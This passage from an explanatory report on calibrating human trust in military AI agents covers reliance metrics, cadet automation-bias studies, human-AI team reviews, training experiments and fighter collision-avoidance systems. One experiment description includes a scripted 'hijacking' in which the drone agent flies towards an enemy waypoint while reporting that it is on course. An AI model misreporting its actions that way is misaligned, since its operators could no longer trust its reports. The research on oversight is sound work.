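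A trust rating can show whether trust is calibrated only if someone compares it with the agent's test record. Six out of seven is too high for an agent that fails half the time and may be too low for one that almost never fails. A single score also hides differences in how much a person trusts each kind of output. An analyst who rightly trusts the hypothetical imagery agent's "civilian" labels more than its "military" ones might give it a middling score, and so might a colleague who half-trusts every label.

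*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, most of which also collected ratings. It concludes that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

The US Army has found that even writing a good questionnaire is hard. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the weapons work. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the laboratory's work with 114 soldiers at six events. They argue that existing scales rest mostly on answers from civilians, or from young service members with little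 field experience, and don't capture what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. In their draft questionnaire, they asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

The events began with a tabletop wargame for 13 soldiers. Ten soldiers then watched demonstrations of small drones, 26 used armed robots in a simulator, 18 took part in field exercises against an opposing force, and 23 joined an exercise that linked new sensors and weapons on one network. In the live firing, 18 soldiers used an armed drone and six used an armed four-legged robot. The drone users worked in three groups with different levels of success, which is a good way to test whether trust follows performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing their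 data when they published, and they reported no trust scores.

Mezzacappa and colleagues checked the draft questionnaire with a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. If the questions measured trust, the answers should have fallen into groups that make sense as parts of trust. Three of the four groups looked meaningful: whether the machine works and follows the plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively. The researchers concluded that the draft may not be a clear measure of trust, and suggested that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

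The analysis drew on 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for this method, and a larger one might give a clearer result. For now, a higher score on the draft could mean that soldiers trust a robot more, or only that they consider it less dangerous.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can also show what kind of system officers want. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the services' future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the Army had used in a large, imaginary war, and rated their trust in each version from one to five. Nine features varied at random, including the system's precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. This made it possible to estimate how much each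 feature affected trust.

Most of the factors affected the officers' trust. On a scale Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 with the largest number of civilian deaths. Regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

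In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko writes that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and he calls them a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military. A month later he gave the survey to almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept an inaccurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

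These results count against the idea that officers automatically defer to machines, at least when they have time to think. They are weaker evidence of what officers would do, because Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology but his survey records a rating. The officers did not have to decide a case, give up an answer of their own or work against a deadline. They also knew how the system had performed and how many people had died, whereas an officer in a headquarters has to act before knowing either. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. One respondent wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. It would take an exercise to find out whether that officer would ask for the same figure when tired and anxious.

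### Complying with an alert and relying on silence

Once people are using an agent, an observer can count how often they accept its output. Raees and Papangelis describe two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the agent's, and the switch fraction is the share in which the person changes an answer after seeing the agent's. A headquarters could also count overrides. These numbers don't measure whether the person was right to agree, switch or override. If the imagery agent mislabels 2 percent of vehicles, a commander should hope for a low override rate, but an inattentive analyst would produce one too.

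Viewing time is a more direct measure of automation bias, because it gives some idea of whether the analyst searched for evidence. The software can record whether an analyst opened the original image and for how long. But a brief look may be enough for an easy case, and an analyst can study an image for half a minute and notice only what the label suggests. Viewing time is most informative when it drops steadily while the difficulty of the cases stays the same.

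Observers also have to watch what people do when the agent raises no alert. In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which in his narrower use of the word is taking no action because there is no alert. A person may do one without the other. For example, after a week of false alarms, an analyst may stop responding to "military" labels but still assume that every vehicle labelled "civilian" is harmless.

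Compliance with the imagery agent is easy to measure by counting how many of the 680 vehicles it labelled "military" the analyst examines. Reliance on its "civilian" labels is harder to measure because only ten of the 9,320 vehicles with that label are really military. A supervisor who rechecked 500 of the vehicles labelled "civilian" at random would probably find none of the ten, and could not tell whether the analyst would have caught them. Testers can avoid this problem by inserting images of military vehicles that the agent is known to mislabel as civilian and counting how many the analyst finds.

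An analyst's trust can be well calibrated when the agent raises an alert but poorly calibrated when it doesn't. A single score for both cases would hide the second problem, which is more dangerous because the analyst could miss a rocket launcher.

### Counting four outcomes

To measure how well someone uses advice, experimenters need to know what the person would have decided without it. So in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave an answer, saw the agent's, and could then change their own. The experimenters also know the correct answer.

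Cases in which the person and the agent initially disagree are the most informative, because when they agree, the person's final answer shows little about the agent's influence. An older measure counts any wrong answer that matches the agent's as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. A method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 avoids this by counting only initial disagreements. It measures how often the person switches to the agent's answer when the agent is right and how often they keep their own answer when the agent is wrong.

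Suppose two soldiers each disagree with the agent in 200 cases. Each case has only two options, so either the soldier or the agent must be right. For each soldier, the agent is right in 140 cases and the soldier in 60.

| What happens | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right, soldier switches | 126 | 110 |
| Agent right, soldier doesn't switch (under-reliance) | 14 | 30 |
| Agent wrong, soldier switches (over-reliance) | 45 | 12 |
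| Agent wrong, soldier doesn't switch | 15 | 48 |
| Final answers right, out of 200 | 141 | 158 |

A soldier who always followed the agent would get 140 answers right, so A's own judgement adds only one correct answer. A follows the agent almost blindly, switching to its answer in 90 percent of cases when it is right and 75 percent when it is wrong. B switches in 79 percent of cases when the agent is right but only 20 percent when it is wrong, and gets 18 more answers right than a soldier who always followed the agent.

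A trust questionnaire might show that A trusts the agent more than B does, but it would not show that A follows the agent almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. Counting how often each soldier accepts correct advice would rank A above B. The final score ranks B first, but a commander who saw only A's score of 141 could easily mistake it for a sign of good teamwork, because A would have got only 60 of these cases right alone.

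The same reasoning works for any agent. If p is the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, h the share of those in which the person switches, and f the share of the agent's errors that the person accepts, the person's final share of right answers is p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f). Someone who always follows the agent scores p. A person therefore does better than that only if the agent's errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject. Soldier A catches 15 errors and rejects 14 correct answers, while Soldier B catches 48 and rejects 30.

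Sixty wrong answers give only a rough estimate of how often a soldier accepts wrong advice. B accepted 12 of them, so B's true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 32 percent. A good agent makes few errors, so testers would need a very large sample to collect enough of them naturally, and will usually have to plant some. If they plant too many, though, the soldiers will notice that the agent is often wrong and become more sceptical than they would be at work.

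Answering first may also make people more independent of the agent, because they have already committed to an answer. An analyst who sees the agent's label before looking at the vehicle has no first answer to defend. People may therefore do better in this kind of experiment than in a headquarters.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

The most direct evidence on how future officers use AI advice comes from an experiment that researchers first ran on the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

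After five practice rounds with feedback, people identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. They then received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and was either right or wrong. These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, people received no advice and could not change their answer.

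People switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. According to the study's statistical model, those who knew least about AI switched to follow the advice about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion to AI among beginners and automation bias among people with a little knowledge, with experts relying on it more appropriately. Because a switch can be right or wrong, these rates show who was most easily persuaded but can't by themselves show who was over-relying. Without help, people averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

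Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with West Point cadets. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey, in 2022, who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets, 2025 | Public, 2022 |
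|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched after advice, according to the tables | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after advice, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of easier rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
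| "Rejected" right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On these figures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but their trust score was only slightly higher. A commander who saw only the questionnaire scores would have expected the two groups to behave alike.

Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. By the text's figures, they switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was said to have completed extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. In the comparison group, the testing label had almost no effect (11.7 against 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, and it is encouraging that future officers care about test results. But the experiment assigned right and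 wrong advice at random, so the cadets could not use the label to judge whether the advice was correct. Their response shows that they believe what they hear about testing, which is useful if the test report is honest but a weakness if it omits the untested conditions.

Kahn and colleagues compared right and wrong advice only in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves. Their totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so the 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures include rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are better measures of how often people followed wrong advice because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong.

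The figure for rejecting right advice has a more serious problem. Cadets reportedly rejected right advice in 229 of the 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. They would have had to start with the wrong answer at least that often, yet they got 77 percent right in the practice rounds. The 229 rounds probably include many in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. If so, the study does not show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and the public were equally averse.

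The switching rates in the text are also about half those in the tables, which suggests a different denominator, but Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public in both sets of figures, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they can't prove it. The experiment did not train anyone, and the two groups it compared differed in many other ways. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as evidence that training works.

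The most important difference may be skill at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing lose nothing, on average, by switching to someone else's answer, and they have good reason to switch if they hear that the adviser is well tested. The public's apparent automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing the answer. Cadets got 77 percent right, so they had better reason to keep their own answers, regardless of what West Point had taught them about AI.

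The cadets' skill also means the study may understate how much better they resisted wrong advice. With two options, only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to the wrong one, and cadets presumably started with the right answer more often. If half the advice was wrong and first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 10 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder than practice. The gap in behaviour is probably real, but its cause is uncertain.

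Kahn and colleagues tried to separate the causes with a statistical model that controlled for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, which suggests that practice scores don't explain everything, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The model also casts doubt on the idea that AI education made the difference, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once it controlled for which group they were in. General military training could still have helped, as could the traits that led these students to choose West Point and be admitted.

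The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common and their mistakes well known. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person would still know little about AI. The first point is fair, but experience with chatbots could change how people treat an AI's advice without changing how well they identify aircraft. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of attending West Point from the effect of answering in 2025, because every cadet did both. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

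Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study is good evidence that a group of future officers can resist wrong AI advice on a simple task. To find out whether training is the reason, researchers would need to train a randomly chosen group of soldiers, leave the rest untrained, and test both groups at the same time.

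Kahn and colleagues point out that the experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because everyone answered before receiving advice and those who received none could not change their answers. A cadet who resists a bad recommendation about one aircraft might still fail to look for another that the agent has missed.

### Whether the team beats its better member

To learn whether pairing a person with an agent was worthwhile, experimenters have to compare the team with the person alone and with the agent alone, because measures of individual reliance can't settle that question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that made both comparisons, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual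 scores.

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Teams did better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

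Arithmetic may also explain part of it. Suppose the agent that soldiers A and B use improves until it is right in 180 of 200 disagreements, but both soldiers keep their old habits. A blind follower would now get 180 right, A would get 167 and B about 157. B is still much better at telling good advice from bad, but rejects more than a fifth of the agent's correct answers, which are now much more numerous. With these habits, B does better than a blind follower only if the agent is right in fewer than about 79 percent of disagreements. B has to become more willing to switch when the agent improves, and B's old record does not show whether B will.

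These results come mostly from laboratories. Armed forces can't always replace a team with whichever member performs better alone, because law or policy may require a person to make the decision. In that case, it is more useful to compare the team with the person alone, and the teams did well in that comparison. The experiments also measured only certain kinds of performance. An agent that is more accurate on average might still make rare mistakes that no commander would accept.

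The AI in the 2024 review was mostly older software that made predictions or classified things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images, and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that also tested the AI by itself, the team again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

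AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The comparison with the better member uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and individual results varied widely in both reviews. Even so, the update reached the same conclusion from an almost entirely different set of experiments, which makes it less likely that the earlier finding applied only to older AI.

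In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as a hypothesis to test in further experiments, because teams that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

One promising approach is to have the imagery agent sort the vehicles first, so that the analyst examines only those it labelled "military". The brigade would then have to measure how many military vehicles the agent missed, because the analyst would have no chance to notice them.

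## Training people to work with the agent

A commander who finds that analysts accept too many of the agent's wrong labels can try to improve the agent or train the analysts. Good training leads people to reject the agent's errors more often without also rejecting more of its correct answers. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is likely to increase both kinds of rejection. Analysts need to practise with the agent they will use to learn which of its outputs to doubt.

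### From the test report to the exercise review

Instructors can start with the agent's test report, but they should explain what its results mean for the analysts' own work. For the invented imagery agent, they should teach how often each kind of label is right in the area where the analysts will work, rather than "95 percent accurate." Analysts should then work out for themselves how those rates change when the brigade moves. The briefing also has to list the untested conditions.

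Before showing any results, an instructor might ask each analyst to write down how many of the agent's next 100 labels will be right. Comparing the guess with the actual number takes a few minutes and shows each analyst whether they expect too much or too little of the agent.

Analysts should then watch the agent fail. They will probably remember seeing a combine harvester labelled "military" with high confidence longer than they would remember a written description of the error. They also need to see launchers that the agent labels "civilian", because no alert would point these out in ordinary work. Instructors should mix these failures with a realistic number of successes, since seeing only failures could teach people to ignore the agent.

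PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with one unreliable drone among reliable ones. Their distrust of it did not appear to spread to the others, though some researchers worry that this can happen. Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who worked on the experiment, cautioned that the sample was small and that others need to repeat it.

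Analysts should next practise overriding the agent at working speed, with planted errors. Instructors should score both the errors that analysts catch and the correct answers that they reject, because scoring only the caught errors would reward suspicion. Analysts should also do some sessions without the agent, because people lose skills they don't use.

After each exercise, the instructor can compare the agent's label, the analyst's decision and the true answer. The discussion should cover the evidence the analyst used, because someone who rejected a wrong label on a hunch was only lucky. For this review, the crew needs access to the agent's record, which secrecy can prevent. In 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot aboard, in trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Breaking Defense (2024), officials described the results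 as impressive but withheld the agent's win-loss ratio on national security grounds. They may have good reason to keep it from the public, but pilots who will fly with such an agent need it.

### Warnings and practice in a drone-team experiment

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of preparing people for an agent's failures. The researchers recruited 60 people in and around Arizona State University and formed 30 teams, ten for each kind of training and ten for a control. In each team, one participant navigated a simulated drone and the other photographed targets on the ground. They were told that the pilot was a "synthetic" agent, but it was a person in another room following a script, which let the researchers produce failures on cue.

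Every team had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. The control teams learned the controls, their roles and the order in which to exchange information.

Teams in calibration training also learned that the agent was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent with it. During practice, the agent was slow to reply, and a researcher told them to resend their message because the agent might be malfunctioning.

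In coordination training, the slides encouraged people to share essential information. During practice, the agent sent or asked for that information after 20 seconds, rather than the 60 it waited in the other groups. The researchers hoped people would pick up the habit from the agent.

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the other four had two. Some were equipment failures, such as a blank display or a broken link between photographer and pilot. In others the agent failed, by misunderstanding messages or setting the wrong speed and altitude. In a simulated hijacking, it flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. To overcome a failure, a team had to work around it and get a good photograph within a time limit, usually seven minutes.

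| Compared with control teams | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the agent's failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better | No clear difference |
| Sharing information without being asked | Better | No clear difference |
| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
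| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Calibration training changed how teams responded to one statement about trust, but not how well they coped when the agent failed. In teams given this training, agreement with "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, and ended higher than in both other groups. Johnson and colleagues conclude that these teams had expected failures and so lost less trust when they happened.

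That may be right, but if the training had lowered expectations, these teams should have trusted the agent less than the others after the trouble-free first mission. The researchers report a difference only after the fifth mission. Trust ratings that hold steady through four missions with failures could also mean that people had stopped treating failures as evidence. The researchers did not compare the ratings with the agent's actual reliability, so the experiment cannot show whether trust was better calibrated.

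Johnson and colleagues point out that only the agent could fly the drone. When it failed, the others could only keep working with it or give up, so knowing how far to trust it was of little use to them. Calibration training might help an imagery analyst more, because the analyst can ignore the label and open the original picture. The content of the training may also have mattered. Resending a message can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't fix a hijacking, which the teams could overcome only by contacting an outside intelligence channel.

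The coordination result is more encouraging. A single practice mission with an agent that shared information more readily changed how people worked for the rest of the day, even after the agent returned to its slower script. The coordination teams ended up trusting the agent less than the calibration teams did, but they were the only group that handled its failures better than the control teams. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

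### How pilots came to accept automatic ground avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) protects fighter pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. According to slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), from the air safety investigators' society ASASI, engineers had been developing the system since 1983 or earlier, and it met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save lives.

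Pilots had some reason to be wary. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had already carried six manual warning systems, which often annoyed pilots by warning them too early. Pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings also could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

Professional pride and rumour added to the resistance. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that some decision-makers believed good pilots don't crash. Several test pilots told the researchers that the system would help their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Other people said it didn't work, citing the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it installed.

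The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system ranked three aims: to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with their flying, and it could not prevent a crash once it was off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the designers worked out what counted as interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The designers used these flights to set a threshold, so the system acts only when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

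This was a direct answer to the problem of rare events that Parasuraman and Riley had described, since imminent crashes are very rare.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The biggest reason the pilots trusted it was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in flight tests, a display that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training. Koltai and colleagues, who studied the same group, add that pilots were more willing to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it. This is a reason to choose instructors from the crews who will use an agent.

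Eleven of the pilots marked their early and later trust on a graph like Lee and See's, where the diagonal represents ideal calibration. Most began well below the line and ended slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to healthy scepticism. But the horizontal axis showed the system's capability as each pilot perceived it, so a pilot who overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would still be on the line. The researchers also acknowledge that these pilots had helped to develop the system, which may have made them favourable to it.

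Pilots' acceptance of the system created a new risk that they would fly lower because they had it. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. The display added to the worry. It shows two arrowheads that move closer together as the aircraft nears the ground and touch when the system takes over. They warn pilots in time to recover without help, but a bold pilot could use them to see how low they can go. Pilots who test systems during development mostly wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who test them for operational use wanted them on.

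The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013. Its first credited save was in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* recounts that in May 2016 a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled his aircraft upright. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes the declassified cockpit footage. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, now counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

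Saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone. Koltai and colleagues found that pilots viewed the system more favourably after experiencing it working, but they collected their data before it entered service, so their results can't show how later saves affected trust. Pilots also need to know how often the system failed to prevent a crash or intervened unnecessarily, which a count of saves leaves out. The Air Force continued to study trust after installation. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots over the first year of a field study, and researchers visited bases from Alaska to South Korea.

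### Where a pilot should look while the agent flies

Auto-GCAS takes control for a few seconds, but a tactical autopilot might fly an entire dogfight while the pilot does other work. The pilot must therefore keep deciding how closely to watch it, because constant watching leaves little benefit from having the autopilot and never looking may mean missing an error.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a test of an aid for this problem at the University of Iowa, partly funded by DARPA. Pilots flew through live combat manoeuvres in which the researchers simulated an autonomous agent's control of the aircraft. During the manoeuvres, the pilots did other tasks from the same combat scenario, with and without the aid, a system that helped them divide their attention. The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, head posture, workload, trust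 and task performance. With the aid, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

A presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, outlines how an aid of this kind can work. Sensors track a pilot's heart rate, skin response and gaze, and software records whether the pilot takes over from the autopilot or attends to other tasks. The software compares the level of trust these signs suggest with the autopilot's record in similar situations. If the two don't match, the aid could prompt the pilot to check the autopilot more or less often.

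The Iowa result is promising for workload, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. An earlier Iowa study, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues), measured signs of trust in live flight but left distinguishing appropriate trust from too much or too little to future work. A harder test would make the agent fail on some flights and record whether pilots look back at it in time. Pilots could also come to trust the aid itself too much.

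### When a surprising action may be the right one

Because Auto-GCAS always makes the same manoeuvre, a pilot who sees it do something else can assume that it has failed. An agent that chooses its own route may surprise its operator and still be right. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, encountered this problem in flight tests. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) calls it "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected".

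Aircrews have traditionally treated unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. Search argues that operators who treat agents this way will discard the improvisation that makes the agents worth buying. In his example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. The operator would have to decide whether that was a clever solution or a fault.

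Search proposes a single manual for supervising agents on all aircraft with the same control software. The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. For example, an agent trained for close air support over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support over an area of another shape, whereas a human pilot would find the change of mission harder. Simulations would show how reliable the agent is on each task, and crews would compare the inputs they expect that day with those the agent has trained on.

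A task would also count as harder for the agent when it needs more commands than the operator has the attention to give. According to Search, one person might supervise hundreds of aircraft on fixed patrols, but a pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage only one command every five minutes.

Classifying tasks this way makes sense, because how difficult people find a task is a poor predictor of an AI model's errors. His advice that operators should judge surprises on their merits is harder to follow. The first time one of these aircraft flew with the shared autonomy software, the agent only had to hold its speed and altitude inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a collision. He had controlled test conditions and an expert on call. A combat pilot may have neither, and a jet flying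 at 900 kilometres an hour covers 75 kilometres in the five minutes between commands.

Before take-off, crews could do much of the work of judging when to stop an agent that does something surprising. Let q be the share of surprising actions that are faults, L the harm from letting a faulty action continue, and B the benefit lost by stopping a good one. Stopping a surprising action is better when q × L > (1 − q) × B, which is the same as q > B ÷ (B + L).

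Suppose an agent makes 1,000 turns, five of them faulty, and its operator is surprised by 20, including all five faults. The fault rate is then 25 percent among surprising turns, compared with 0.5 percent overall. Over empty sea, L might be no larger than B, which puts the threshold at 50 percent or higher, so the operator should let a surprising turn continue. Near other aircraft, a collision might be 100 times as bad as a missed opportunity. That lowers the threshold to about 1 percent, so the operator should stop a surprising turn immediately, even though it is probably fine. This assumes that stopping is safe, as it was with Search's planned heading.

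After training, an operator who knows the agent well might find only ten of the 1,000 turns surprising. If those ten still include the five faults, half of the surprises are faults. Surprise therefore becomes a better warning sign as operators learn the agent's habits, which favours long practice with the agent over teaching crews to welcome surprises in general.

Search also wants probabilities to replace intuition, but concedes they will be hard to calculate. Sensors may produce worse data in combat than in a simulator, and a bug in the latest software update can make an agent with a perfect training record unreliable. A crew without good figures would do better to decide in advance in which tasks they will let a surprising action continue and in which they will stop it at once.

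Other advocates of these aircraft want fewer surprises. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argues that getting the concepts and software right at the start will ensure the aircraft do what is "needed and expected". The two views are partly compatible, because operators who help develop an agent will learn to predict more of its behavior.

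### Widening the agent's authority in steps

Crews should gain experience with an agent while its mistakes can do little harm. Janes reports that DARPA's air combat programme planned to progress in this way, from simulation to drones and then to a full-scale aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey recommends starting with narrow uses, where operators have a good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system.

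A unit also needs to write down what would justify each increase in the agent's authority and what would reverse it. Otherwise, a few weeks without problems can seem like reason enough to let the agent do more. For the invented imagery agent, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels images after analysts have finished, for comparison only | It meets its error limits on the brigade's own imagery | Not applicable |
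| 2 | Chooses which vehicles analysts examine first | At least 80% of its "military" labels are right in that area, and analysts accept no more than one planted error in five | It exceeds its error limits, its software changes, or conditions move outside those tested |
| 3 | Sends "military" labels to other units as unconfirmed sightings, which an analyst can withdraw | New tests and a new approval for any further authority | At least 12 of 50 randomly chosen "military" labels in a week are wrong, or any condition from step 2 applies |

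Where 2 percent of vehicles are military, only 28 percent of the agent's "military" labels are right, so it would stay at step 2. On the road near the front, 89 percent are right, and the same agent could move to step 3 if the analysts also passed. It would have to return to step 2 when the brigade left that road, so its authority applies only in a particular place and with a particular crew.

The weekly limit of 12 errors is a compromise between reacting too often and reacting too late. If the agent's "military" labels are still right 89 percent of the time, it would make 12 or more errors by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. If accuracy had fallen to 70 percent, errors would reach the limit in about 86 percent of weeks. A lower limit would detect smaller declines but would also send a sound agent back more often.

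Most of the Auto-GCAS test pilots were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. They accepted this complete authority for a single manoeuvre in the last 1.5 seconds, which is no evidence that they would accept it for choosing a target.

### What the services teach

Governments have accepted in principle that military users of AI need training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That is close to a definition of calibrated trust, though each state decides what the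 training involves.

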